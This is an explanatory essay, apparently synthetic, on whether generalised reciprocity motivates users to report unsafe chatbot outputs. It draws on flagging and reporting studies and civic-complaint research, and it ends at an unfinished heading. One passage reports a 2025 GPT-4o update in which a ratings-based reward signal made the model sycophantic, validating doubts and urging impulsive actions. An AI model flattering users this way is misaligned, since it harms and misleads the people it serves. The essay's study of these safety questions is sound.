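# Generalised reciprocity and voluntary user reporting of unsafe AI outputs

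## Safety reports and the forms of reciprocity

Generalised reciprocity means helping someone who has not helped you, because others have helped you or because you expect others in the group to help you later. Sociologists and biologists use the idea to explain why people do favours for strangers. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) found it among social media users who flag harmful posts. Flagging means using a platform's own button or form to ask the platform to review a piece of content.

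AI chatbots have similar buttons that let users report dangerous answers to the company. Reporting is usually unpaid and optional. Companies also look for unsafe outputs by testing models before release and running automated detectors afterwards. The voluntary reporting layer is the part of this safety system that depends on reports users choose to send without pay. It is not yet known whether generalised reciprocity can sustain that layer, and there is little direct research on this in AI products. Most of the evidence about the motive comes from laboratory games and social media, and much of the public information about reporting in AI products comes from the companies that run them.

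### The path of a safety report

A safety report is a user's notice to a company or public office that an AI output was dangerous, illegal or harmful. For example, a parent might ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how much of a common painkiller to give a small child, and get a dose several times too high. To report the answer, the parent first has to recognise that it is harmful, which is difficult because someone who knew the right dose would probably not have asked. They then have to find the reporting channel and make the effort to submit a report. Staff or software at the company triage the report, sorting it by credibility and urgency before anyone investigates. The company may then change the model, a filter around it, or the policy behind both.

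To report a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI tells users to tap the thumbs down under the message, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. The steps are the same on phones and on the web. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, single responses, shared links, forum posts and GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT that users can publish). ChatGPT Sites has no reporting option inside the product, so OpenAI sends its users to a form.

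This route is short, but a user could still doubt that it is meant for them. OpenAI invites reports of content that may violate its terms of use or the law. A parent who recognises a wrong dose as a bad answer may not think it violates terms of use, which mostly set rules for users. The label "Safety or Legal concern" fits a wrong dose better, but the parent sees it only after two taps.

Users can drop out at each stage of reporting, and the losses multiply. If half of the users who see a harmful answer recognise it, half of those find the reporting channel, and half of those submit, then one harmful answer in eight produces a report. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why any motive can have only a limited effect. Wanting to help other users may lead someone to look for the channel and finish the form, but it won't help a parent recognise that a dose is wrong, and it doesn't control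 what the company does with the report.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists three ways the company monitors its services: automated detection, user reports and human review. When OpenAI finds a violation, it considers legal requirements, severity and past violations before choosing a response. It may restrict an account, warn a user, stop the sharing of specific content, block search results, limit access to a GPT or remove a forum post. Retraining the model is not among the listed responses, but the list concerns content moderation, so OpenAI may still change models because of reports.

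OpenAI's reporting instructions come closest to the parent's case. The company's Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may apply filters or other mitigations to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources in later answers. That would help if the wrong dose came from a bad website, but presumably less if the model produced the number without using a website. It is a separate question whether the parent would ever get an outcome notice, meaning a message about what the company decided or changed because of the report.

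### Ratings, posts and shared models

A safety report is different from a rating, but the two are easy to confuse because ChatGPT's safety route starts with the thumbs-down button. A rating is a thumbs up or thumbs down that records whether the user approves of an AI answer, and it need not concern safety. For example, a user can give a thumbs down to a sensible refusal or a thumbs up to flattery that harms them.

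A company that collects millions of ratings may still have very few safety reports, and some of those ratings may make its product less safe. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal, a score used in training to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Trials with a small number of users had also looked good because those users liked the model.

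The repair also shows how a chatbot differs from a social media feed. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday. That Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with users' messages, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day. Social media moderators who agree with a flag can remove the post for everyone or ban the account. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, so there is usually nothing public to take down. If OpenAI deleted the parent's conversation, another parent could still ask the same question and get the same wrong dose.

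A useful remedy therefore has to change something that many users share. One good report could protect far more people than removing one post would, but it is harder to act on, because the company has to find out whether the model makes the mistake often and whether a fix would make good answers elsewhere worse. The main exception is a conversation that a user has published through a shared link, which is much more like a post. OpenAI can disable the sharing, and according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report the conversation without signing in.

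Companies can also change policies for everyone. In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks for users of all ages. A company might make such a change after internal tests, press coverage, pressure from regulators or user reports, so someone who had once reported an answer about weapons could not tell from the new policy whether their report had contributed.

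### Three kinds of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity is helping someone who has helped you, or whom you expect to help you in return. For example, you water your neighbour's plants in July and she waters yours in August.

In indirect reciprocity, a person who helps others earns a reputation for it, and third parties later help that person because of that reputation. For example, a man is known on his street for lending out his tools, so when his car won't start, neighbours who never borrowed anything from him come out to push it.

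In generalised reciprocity, a person who has been helped goes on to help someone else, without needing a returned favour or a reputation. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* uses the everyday example of holding a door for the next person after someone has held it for you. The favours don't have to match in size. *Paying It Forward*, a paper on public opinion about foreign aid, describes the logic as "giving something if you have received anything".

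Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, separate the three by the information a person uses when deciding whether to help. You can go by how this person treated you, by how this person treated others, or by how people in general have treated you. These can conflict. In one of their examples, Bob has seen Alice let other people down, so by indirect reciprocity he would refuse to help her. But Charlie has just helped Bob, and by generalised reciprocity Bob might now help Alice anyway. (The labels vary between authors. Some count paying it forward as a type of indirect reciprocity, or use the name "upstream reciprocity" for it.)

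Indirect reciprocity gives the parent little reason to report, because the report goes privately to OpenAI and so earns the parent no reputation among other users. Direct reciprocity could operate between the parent and OpenAI if the parent feels well served by the product or hopes for better answers in return. Only generalised reciprocity links the parent to other users, most of whom they will never meet.

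*The Social Contagion of Generosity* treats generalised reciprocity as backward-looking: a person receives help and then helps someone else, plausibly out of gratitude or a feeling of obligation. The definition at the start of this section also covers people who help because they expect the group to help them later, a reason that people who flag posts sometimes give. In many experiments, a participant receives something from a stranger, and researchers measure how much the participant passes on. These experiments test only the backward-looking form, so they are weaker evidence about a chatbot user who has never knowingly benefited from anyone's report and sends one in the hope that others will do the same.

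### Altruism, civic duty and disappointment

The parent might also report for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* defines altruistic behaviour, in the usual sense, as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. An altruistic parent reports so that other children will be safe, and expects nothing back. A parent with a sense of civic duty reports the dose because they feel obliged to, whatever other people do. A parent moved by generalised reciprocity reports because other people have looked out for them, or because they count on other people to do so.

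All three press the same button, and real people mix their motives. The flaggers in the study by Zhang and colleagues spoke of duty as well as reciprocity. *Cooperating through technology*, which examined how strangers help one another in an online community, concluded that such exchange is "not simply altruistic or self-interested". The motives are still worth separating because they fail under different conditions. Someone who reports in expectation of a return, for example, may stop if none comes.

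*The robustness of reciprocity* (Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy, 2020) describes an online experiment with 709 participants. In each round, a participant could give away up to 10 tokens, worth real money, and the experimenters doubled the gift. The other players were simulated and gave random amounts. Compared with people who had no information about the other player's generosity, participants gave back less when that player had given them four tokens or fewer, and more when the player had given five or more.

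That result concerns direct reciprocity. Generalised reciprocity was weaker, with a small but reliable effect. Each extra token a participant received from one person raised the amount they passed on to somebody else by about 0.13 tokens, so a participant who had received ten tokens would pass on about 1.3 more than one who had received nothing.

A second experiment shows that reciprocity can fall sharply while other cooperation continues. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* used a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other then responds. One group received instructions designed to eliminate reciprocity. The estimated tendency to return cooperation was 0.30 in the control group and 0.13 in the instructed group, and the tendency to answer a refusal with a refusal was 0.35 and 0.07. The tendency to cooperate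 whatever the other player did was 0.49 in one group and 0.55 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Neither experiment involved an AI product, and a token game is very different from the situation of a parent with a sick child. The experiments tentatively suggest that users who report out of reciprocity would report less if they came to believe that other people don't report, while users who report out of duty would continue. Altruists don't need a return, but they do want to benefit someone, so they may stop if they conclude that reports achieve nothing. A company's silence could therefore discourage both reciprocators and altruists, for different reasons, and the company couldn't tell from a fall in reports alone which motive had weakened.

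### Why a report is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. A safer chatbot is like this for the people who use it. If the parent's report leads OpenAI to correct the dosage answer, every later user who asks is told the correct dose, including users who have never reported anything.

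Reporting burdens only the parent, who spends time on the form, may have to revisit something upsetting, and may give up some privacy. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if users who have opted out of training give feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Reporting a safety problem inside ChatGPT starts with that same thumbs down. The loss of privacy is real when the conversation is about a child's illness, and it probably matters more in the conversations where harm is most personal.

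Private and public interest in reporting can diverge widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a report takes two minutes and has a one in a thousand chance of producing a fix, which would save each affected user ten minutes. The reporter's own expected gain is 0.6 seconds, but if 100,000 users are affected, their combined expected gain is 1,000 minutes. A user who cares only about themselves reports when *pv* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a fix, *v* the benefit to each user and *c* the effort of reporting. The group is better off whenever *Npv* > *c*, where *N* is the number of users affected. When *N* is large, many worthwhile reports meet the second condition but not the first, and a purely self-interested user would send none of them.

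This is the free-rider problem. *Roots of reciprocity* (Simpson, Harrell and colleagues, 2017) describes it for systems of mutual help in general, where people may be tempted to take without giving back. Yet people do give to strangers, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) mentions blood donation and online restaurant reviews as everyday examples. A review is much like a safety report, since the writer has already eaten the meal and the review mainly helps other diners. Self-interest alone predicts too little reporting, so the reporting that happens must rest largely on something else. There are four main views about what that is and how far it can be trusted.

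The most hopeful view is that generalised reciprocity is enough, and users will keep reporting unsafe outputs for one another's sake. A more guarded view is that this goodwill lasts only when companies respond to reports. Others think goodwill is too weak even if companies respond, and that dependable reporting needs pay, protection for the reporter or a legal duty. A fourth view is that motives matter less than they seem to, because users fail to notice the most serious harms and so cannot report them.

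## The view that users will report for one another's sake

The most hopeful view is that AI companies need little more than a reporting button that people can find. On this view, people already spend time protecting strangers from harmful posts and count on strangers to do the same for them, so they should also report dangerous chatbot answers. Most of the support comes from the interview study by Zhang and colleagues. That study and the surveys and platform records that can be used to test it are all about social media, so they apply to AI products only by analogy.

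### What people who flag say

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had each flagged at least one post in the previous month. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and each participant received $20. The researchers sought out people from marginalised groups, who are more likely to face abuse online. Sixteen of the 25 were Black and four were white. Most were in their twenties and lived in the United States, and they talked mainly about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X). The interviewers asked them to describe a time they had flagged something, what they thought had happened to the flag, and how they would feel about changes such as letting friends see their flags.

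The best evidence that participants flag for others is that they could protect themselves by blocking an abusive account. They used blocking for that, but they often flagged posts to protect other people, because a successful flag removes the post for everybody. Some were thinking of their own children and friends, and others of strangers, especially children and groups that racist posts attack.

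More than half of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study believed that every user is responsible for flagging posts that break a community's norms. One called it a collective duty to keep social media clean. Another compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street, which won't rid the environment of plastic but is a start, and said everyone should do their part. Zhang and colleagues adopted the comparison. They think people who flag, like passers-by who pick up litter, may feel obliged to do it and may do it because their neighbours do, but should be free not to. According to Zhang's 2024 summary of the study, many participants saw flagging as a right and objected to treating it as an obligation, partly because platforms don't pay for it.

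Participants relied on conscience much more than on platform rules, which few had consulted. They decided that a post was wrong and then looked for the closest category. Some began flagging after watching friends do it, and one learned about it from a history teacher, who told him that he could do more about racist content than talk. Friends asked each other to flag particular posts, and one participant said he might do so without checking the post.

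Participants also said that flagging took more effort than it should, because the categories often didn't fit and every platform had different ones. People from groups often targeted for abuse had more flagging to do because they saw more abuse. Several participants didn't want their personal details revealed, and one worried that somebody with bad intentions could get a job as a moderator. A minority had faced retaliation. One received insulting private messages from the owner of an account after she spoke out against a post and flagged it.

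Even in the study that best supports the hopeful view, ignored flags troubled participants. Some had been promised action, then saw the post stay up for weeks, and said this made them less likely to flag again. One now chose carefully which posts to flag, and some had decided that flagging was a "smokescreen" and stopped. Others carried on without knowing whether it worked. One professor said that flagging might only be making her feel better, but that if Facebook did sometimes act on fake posts, she was probably helping other people avoid dangerous information.

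### From posts to chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their findings could inform the design of flags for harmful output from language models, such as a flag in ChatGPT. They propose this for future work and have no data on it. ChatGPT now has a way to report outputs, so the remaining question is whether people would use it for the reasons the participants gave.

Some users would probably report unsafe outputs for one another's sake. The participants didn't need to know whom they were helping, and a parent who reports a wrong dose of painkiller is likewise helping a stranger, the next parent who asks. It should also help that the participants relied on conscience and rarely checked a platform's rules before flagging. OpenAI's terms of use would probably not have put them off. They would have decided that the answer was dangerous and picked the nearest label.

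The risk of retaliation also mostly disappears, because a chatbot answer has no author who can send abuse to the person who reported it. Privacy may be a bigger worry than on social media, though, because a chatbot report may hand over the reporter's own conversation rather than point to somebody else's post.

People have also joined together to report AI-made content. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Taylor Swift fans who felt responsible for protecting her, and who searched X for pornographic deepfakes of her (realistic fake images made with AI) and reported them. This is the closest that the evidence for this view comes to AI outputs, and it suggests that people will act against harmful content whether a person or a machine made it. But the fans were reporting public posts to a social media platform, and the posts had a famous victim to unite them, which a wrong dose in an AI's answer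 does not.

The contrast between flagging and blocking is harder to apply to chatbots. The parent can protect their own child by ignoring the answer and calling a pharmacist, so reporting it is almost entirely a favour to other people. That makes a chatbot report look like a purer case of concern for others than a flag is, but it also leaves users with fewer other reasons to report. On social media, people who flag may get something for themselves. Some participants noticed that posts they had flagged disappeared from their own feeds, one suspected that Twitter automatically blocked the accounts she flagged, and another wanted the platform to remember his flags and show him less of the same. If people flag partly to tidy their own feeds, the number of flags on social media overstates how many reports concern for others would produce in a chatbot.

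The street comparison also depends on the space being shared. Everyone can see litter or a racist post, but most chatbot answers appear on one person's screen. People may feel less responsible for keeping a place clean when they don't share it with anyone.

### One remark about reciprocity

The interviews show that people who flag unsafe outputs often do it for others. The interviews are much weaker evidence that generalised reciprocity is the reason, because people can protect others without having received help or expecting any.

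Zhang and colleagues explicitly interpret a remark by one participant, a 22-year-old fashion designer, as recognition of the norm of generalised reciprocity. He said that flagging will help someone, and that you don't know whether that person is "your friend or your brother". They may be right, but he could also have meant that some of the people who see a harmful post will be people he loves. That would be a reason to flag even if nobody ever flagged anything for him.

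The claim also changes between accounts of the study. An earlier version of the paper, with 22 interviews, describes the belief in generalised reciprocity as an expectation that flagging by many people would help keep online spaces clean. Someone can believe that without expecting a favour in return. The lead author's summary of the work by Zhang and colleagues is stronger and closer to the usual definition, describing users who flag to protect others and "expect the same in return". If many participants did think this way, the motive that the hopeful view depends on exists, but the quotations in the paper mostly express duty and care.

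The participant who talked about plastic bottles shows how hard it is to tell reciprocity from duty. He sounded motivated by reciprocity when he said the world would be better if everyone did it, but he also sounded motivated by duty when he said a single person's effort is worth making even though it can't solve the problem. An interviewer could separate the two motives by asking whether he would still flag posts if he learned that hardly anyone else did, since only someone acting from duty should say yes.

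The choice of participants limits what the study can show about how common these motives are, because everyone interviewed already flagged posts. The sample left out people who saw something harmful and scrolled past it, and those are the people a company would need to persuade. The researchers also didn't follow up with anyone after the interviews, so they couldn't see whether a person who spoke warmly about collective duty was still flagging a year later. A voluntary reporting layer needs people to keep reporting, or a steady supply of new people.

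Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to generalise from, and that participants may have tried to present themselves well. Participants knew a lot about how other people misuse flags, for example by falsely reporting someone's account as spam to get it suspended, but none admitted to doing it themselves. Wanting to look good could also have led them to talk more about protecting others than about annoyance or revenge.

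### Duty among users of a German portal

A larger survey by Quint et al. (2026) avoids some of these problems. It covered people who had reported content to REspect!, a third-party portal, meaning one not run by the company whose product people are reporting. A youth foundation in the German state of Baden-Württemberg runs REspect!, which passes potentially criminal posts to the police. REspect! was Germany's first "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, so platforms must give its reports priority.

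The portal put a survey link in its automatic reply to everyone who filed a report, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people remembering whether they had ever reported anything. The link also exposed the survey to sabotage when people attacked the portal after public announcements about trusted flaggers. Quint et al. removed 156 fake responses, almost a fifth of the total, which left 699 adults who had responded between May 2024 and July 2025. For comparison, they used a survey of 1,353 people from an online panel, with quotas to approximate the German population.

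Of the reporters, 35% chose civic duty as their motive for reporting content in general, 19% chose advocacy for a specific cause, and relatively few chose personal experience of hate speech. The content they reported fits these answers. In 39% of cases it attacked groups that the reporter didn't belong to, compared with 18% that attacked the reporter personally and 2% that attacked someone they knew.

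The survey is good evidence that people report for others, and it covers many more people than the interviews. It provides almost no evidence about reciprocity, because Quint et al. did not offer that as an answer. Besides civic duty, a cause and personal experience, respondents could choose concern for the online community, the view that hate speech is a bad way to treat people, or "other reasons". Someone who reports hate speech because she hopes others would do it for her would have had to choose whichever of these seemed closest, so the survey can't show how many of the 699 had this motive. It supports duty more clearly than reciprocity.

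Not all of the civic answers express goodwill towards other users. Quint et al. count both duty and causes as civic motives, but a campaigner may report opponents' posts as a tactic. Quint et al. note that the popularity of the answer about causes fits the argument that flagging can be strategic.

Frequent reporters were more likely than occasional ones to give a civic motive. Holding characteristics such as age and education constant, Quint et al. estimated the chance of giving one at about 48% for people who had rarely reported to the portal and just over 60% for those who had reported most. Duty may keep people reporting when other motives fade, but people may also come to see reporting as a duty because they have done it often. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

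By contrast, as respondents' negative experiences on social media increased, the estimated chance of a civic motive fell from roughly 61% to just under 40%, and personal reasons became more common. About three-quarters of respondents had been called offensive names online, and about half had received physical threats. If AI users are similar, those whom a chatbot has harmed may report mainly for personal reasons. Their reports would be just as useful to the company, but users would have less reason to report if chatbots did less harm.

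In an open survey question, respondents also explained why they had used REspect! instead of the platform's own reporting button. The main reason was that they thought platforms, especially Facebook and X, did too little about illegal posts. These people still went to the trouble of reporting after losing faith in the platforms, which could encourage a supporter of the hopeful view. But they had found another organisation they trusted, and the survey would not have reached people who lost faith and found no alternative.

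### A narrow group of reporters

Someone who holds the hopeful view could accept that duty matters more than reciprocity, because a company has little reason to care which motive produced a useful report. Duty may even be the more reliable motive, but few people seem to feel it strongly enough to act on it.

The reporters in the German survey were far more politically active than the general population. Within the past year, 84% had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. They were also much further to the left, and leaned towards protection from harm over free speech, whereas the general public leaned towards free speech. About 45% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were more educated than the comparison sample, although Quint et al. attribute part of this gap to that sample having too few highly educated people. Their average age, 47, was close to that of the wider population,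 and 54% were men.

Part of this skew probably comes from the method. The survey was unpaid, and in a typical month only 5% to 11% of people who filed a report took it. People who volunteer for an academic survey may be more civic-minded than those who don't. Using a specialist portal also takes more effort than pressing a button. Quint et al. cite a German survey in which 34% of the general population had reported content to a platform, but only around 5% had reported to an outside organisation. People who use the ordinary button are presumably a less unusual group.

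Even a milder skew would affect which harms a company hears about. Quint et al. worry that moderation based on user reports can amplify a narrow group and create blind spots. In a chatbot, a politically active graduate may be quick to report an answer that demeans a minority but may never ask the question that produces the wrong dose of children's medicine. Users mostly see only their own conversations, so reporting a harmful answer falls to the person who receives it, even if that person is unlikely to report. A few dedicated volunteers can't monitor a chatbot for everyone else as they can a public forum.

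### What goes with willingness to report in China

Surveys in China have also included people who do not already report. For *Users' perception of media content and content moderation*, Zhu and Song (2025) surveyed 500 users of Weibo, a large Chinese platform similar to X, in March 2022. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate how badly five kinds of harmful comment, such as insults and rumours, affect other people. They also rated how fair and how transparent Weibo's reporting system was, and how willing they were to report harmful comments.

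Of these three factors, perceived harm to others had the strongest link with willingness to report. Among respondents whose other answers were the same, those who rated the harm to others one point higher were on average about 0.39 points more willing to report. The corresponding figures were 0.27 for transparency and 0.21 for fairness. Age, gender, education, time on Weibo and past reporting together accounted for 25% of the variation in willingness. This rose to 45% when Zhu and Song added perceived harm to others, and to 58% when they also added people's views of the reporting system.

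These effects are large for a survey of attitudes, and they fit the idea that people report for others' sake. But they don't show that anyone expects anything in return. A person can want to report insults because they think insults do great harm to strangers, without considering what those strangers might do. The survey also measured willingness rather than behaviour. Average willingness was 5.2 out of 7, but agreeing that one would report something is much easier than reporting it. Willing respondents did say they had reported more often in the past, which gives some reason to believe them.

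The link between concern for others and willingness to report was stronger among respondents who thought that humans had less of a role in Weibo's decisions. Zhu and Song suggest that these respondents doubt that the system can judge a report well, so they need to see a more serious harm before they report it. AI companies have both people and software review reports. If Zhu and Song are right, a chatbot user who assumes that software will read the report may not report milder problems.

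An earlier and larger survey also covered harm to the respondent. In *Antecedents of Reporting Harmful Comments*, Xie, Song and Bai (2025) used answers that the polling company Ipsos collected from 3,000 people in March 2021, with quotas to match the official profile of China's internet users. They added together each person's ratings of the effect on themselves and on others, because they considered the two hard to separate on a platform where everyone is connected. Each extra point on this combined scale, which runs from 2 to 14, was associated with about 0.18 points more willingness to report.

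This combined score measures something like a shared interest, which is close to what generalised reciprocity needs. If harmful comments hurt all of us, it makes sense for each of us to report them and hope that others will too. But adding the two ratings together makes it impossible to tell which one matters. Someone worried only about their own peace of mind can get the same score as someone worried only about strangers.

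Xie and colleagues also found that people who held the platform more responsible for dealing with harmful comments were more willing to report them, by about 0.22 points for each point on the scale. Similarly, the participants in the interview study all thought platforms should find harmful content themselves, and most thought users had a responsibility as well. This is encouraging for AI, where users are likely to blame the company for what its model wrote and might have been expected to leave the problem to it.

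Each additional point of perceived transparency was associated with about 0.38 points more willingness. Xie and colleagues connect this to reciprocity through social exchange theory, which explains cooperation by the returns people expect from it. On their account, users are more willing to contribute when they can predict a good outcome. But the return here comes from the platform, which handles the report properly, and requires nothing from other users. This is closer to direct reciprocity between a user and a company. The researchers also warn that their correlations don't establish causes. A person who likes a platform may both call it transparent and be happy to help it.

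### What reporters on Weibo do

Records of actual reports avoid the gap between intentions and behaviour. Weibo publishes details of reports of fake news, including who made them. Shen, Liu and Li (2025), in *Motivational duality and fake news reporting behavior*, gathered 24,853 of these reports and more than 4 million posts by 15,256 of the people who had made them. They inferred motives from how often each person's posts used words from two lists, rather than asking people about their motives. They took frequent use of words associated with power, status and achievement as a sign of self-regarding motivation, and frequent use of words associated with concern for others as a sign of other-regarding motivation.

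People who often used both kinds of word in their posts reported the most. Among people with the same overall score, those who scored similarly on the two lists reported more than those who scored high on one and low on the other. Word counts are a loose measure of motivation, and the full model explained only 11% of the variation in reporting, although basic facts about users and their accounts explained less than 1%. The result casts some doubt on the view that people report purely for others' sake. Shen and colleagues argue that people are most likely to act morally when doing so also serves their own interests, for instance by improving their reputation.

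The difference between two groups of users supports this. Verified users, whose real identities Weibo has checked and made public, reported more when their self-regarding score was higher than their other-regarding score. Unverified users reported most when their other-regarding score was higher. Shen and colleagues think verified users have more to gain because a good deed adds to a named person's reputation. This is indirect reciprocity, and it works on Weibo because other people can see who made a report. An AI developer would have to make reporters visible or do without this motive.

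Everyone in this sample had made at least one report, so the study can't explain why some people report and others never do, but it does give a rough idea of how often people reported again. Shen and colleagues' average for the logarithm of reports per person implies that at least 88% had made only one. Most respondents in the German survey had likewise reported to REspect! only once, and a small group had sent a disproportionate share of the reports. People may have flagged other content that neither study counted, but these channels seem to depend on many people who report once and a few who report often.

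A company can tolerate that if new people keep arriving, and on Weibo they seem to have done so for years. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) uses eleven million public moderation cases from 2012 to 2021 to study the people who report, the platform and the users who serve as jurors. Reporting on that scale over a decade is probably the best evidence that a system can keep receiving reports from its users, but it is weak evidence that they report for one another's sake. Xie and colleagues cite an argument that fan groups on Chinese platforms use reporting to silence rivals, and those reports also count toward the total. An AI company could not rely on such reports, because a user who is given a wrong dose in a private chat has no rival to silence.

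## The view that goodwill lasts only when reports are answered

On the guarded view, people who flag posts do want to protect others, as they say, but they keep reporting only while they believe that their reports have an effect. Some of the interviewees who stopped flagging had lost that belief. If AI users are similar, a company that never answers their reports will gradually lose their goodwill.

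Unanswered reports are a particular problem for generalised reciprocity. Users can't see one another's reports, so the company's response is most of the evidence they have that reports protect anybody.

The research behind this view concerns potholes, pavements, rubbish, blood donation, medicines, online games and suggestion schemes. None of it involved an AI product, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

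### Four ways to answer a report

A company or public office can respond to a report in at least four ways. It can send a receipt, confirming only that the report arrived, or an outcome notice, giving the result. It can make a visible fix, which people can see even if nobody writes to them. It can also publish totals showing how many reports came in and what happened to them overall. The parent who reported a wrong dose of painkiller might get an automatic thank-you, or a message saying that the company had corrected the answer. They might ask again and see the right dose, or read in an annual report that the company had received 4,000 reports about medical answers.

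The strongest causal evidence is for visible fixes. In a randomised experiment in Buenos Aires, fixes led neighbours to report more, but not the people who had first complained. There is fairly good evidence for outcome notices from blood donation, and much less evidence that receipts or published totals keep people reporting. Many studies also combine several kinds of response, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

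### Potholes and second reports

FixMyStreet is a British website, created by the charity mySociety, for reporting potholes, broken street lights and other local problems. A user marks the place on a map and writes a short description, and the site forwards the report to the council. Making a report, like reporting an unsafe AI output, takes a few minutes, is unpaid and may help many strangers. Unlike most chatbot users, the reporter can walk past later to see whether anything has changed.

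Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, used the site's records to study who reports again. They adapted a formula that political scientists use for voting and called it the "calculus of participation":

*R* = *P* × *B* − *C*

People report when the net reward, *R* = *PB* − *C*, is above zero. *P* is the chance that the report succeeds, *B* is the value of success and *C* is the effort of reporting, as in the condition *pv* > *c* for a purely self-interested user. But *B* can also include benefits to others, so the formula covers altruists as well as people who only want their own road mended. People don't know *P*, so they guess it and revise the guess when they see what happens to their report.

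Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent would gladly spend 40 minutes to get the wrong dose corrected for everyone, and that a report takes two minutes. If they think a report has a 10% chance of leading to a correction, it is worth four minutes to them, so they send it. If getting no reply lowers their estimate to 4%, the next report is worth only 1.6 minutes, so they don't send it, even though they care about other families as much as before.

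The records covered 399,364 reports by 154,957 people. The median user had reported once, and one person had sent 2,108 reports. In the raw figures, 24.1% of people reported again if the site listed their first problem as fixed, compared with 13.6% of the rest. But reporters had supplied about 80% of the "fixed" marks, and people who come back to update a report are already keen users, which may explain part of the gap.

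Sjoberg and colleagues therefore left out everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. For the rest, they checked whether the council or another user had marked the first problem as fixed within 35 days, and counted only new reports sent after that period and within a year of the first report. They estimated that 18.2% of people would report again after a fix and 11.6% without one, a relative increase of 57%.

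Potholes weren't chosen for mending at random, so the 57% may overstate the effect of mending them. People who write clear reports may get quicker repairs and may also be more likely to report again. Others may report small problems, which are easier to fix and more common. Sjoberg and colleagues controlled for the council, the date and whether the report included a photo, which they treated as a sign of enthusiasm. The estimate hardly changed in a further check that divided the problems into 187 categories, which makes it less likely that small problems explain the result. But a photo is a rough measure of enthusiasm, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate causal effects. The figure could also be too low, because they counted any fix after day 35 as no fix.

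The study may measure the effect of hearing about a repair as much as the effect of the repair itself. When a council or another user marked a problem as fixed, FixMyStreet emailed the person who had reported it. If a council mended a road but nobody updated the site, the study counted the problem as not fixed.

More than four in five people didn't report again within a year of a fix, perhaps because many had nothing else to report. Most of those who did would probably have returned anyway, since 11.6% returned without a fix, compared with 18.2% after one. Responses seem to matter, but duty, habit and the number of potholes on a person's route probably matter more. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Sjoberg and colleagues call the effect on the total number of reports small, but their estimate implies that people sent nearly twice as many after a fix.

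### Repairs that neighbours could see

To separate cause from correlation, Trucco (2017), in *Broken Cities*, randomised the order of pavement repairs in Buenos Aires. The city government had a backlog of complaints about broken pavements and extra money to deal with some of them. Trucco selected complaints from different people about different blocks, and randomly assigned 509 blocks to be repaired first and 587 to wait. Between September 2015 and January 2016, the city completed 91% of the repairs it had promised to make first.

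In the month after repairs began, residents made about 20% more complaints about other problems on the repaired blocks and adjoining ones. Trucco calculates that repairing all 1,096 pavements would have raised that month's complaints from 2,383 to 2,922. The increase was mainly in requests about pavements and trees, which had the most unmet demand. The increase faded after a month, but complaints didn't then fall below their usual level, so residents hadn't just made their usual complaints earlier.

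The increase in requests came from residents other than the original complainants, mostly people with no complaint on record since January 2013. The original complainants contacted the city about faults in the new pavement but asked for no other work.

The original complainants did not respond most, though a supporter of the guarded view might have expected them to, since the city had finally done what they asked. One possible reason is that they had waited 270 days on average. Trucco found that repairs had less effect the longer a complaint had waited, with no clear effect once the wait exceeded eight months. Another possible reason is that many of them had only one thing to complain about.

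The neighbours may have learned that complaining works, or the repairs may just have made them notice other broken things. To separate these explanations, Trucco used older records covering 22,315 blocks. Complaints rose near repairs that residents had requested, but didn't clearly rise near repairs that officials had initiated or where utility companies had dug up the pavement. This suggests that people were responding to evidence that the city acts on requests, although it is unclear how they could tell why a particular repair was happening.

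The pattern looks a little like generalised reciprocity, because people benefited from a stranger's complaint and then made complaints that would benefit others. But self-interest explains it just as well, since a resident who asks the city to prune the tree outside her house is probably doing so for her own benefit.

A visible result can thus recruit people who have never reported anything, which would help a voluntary reporting layer replace those who report only once. But a corrected chatbot answer is less visible than a new pavement. The next parent who asks gets the right dose without knowing that the answer was once wrong or that someone reported it. To get a similar effect, an AI company would have to publicise its corrections, for instance by listing answers it had changed because of users' reports. People might take much less notice of a list than of the pavement outside their door.

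### Answering the people who report

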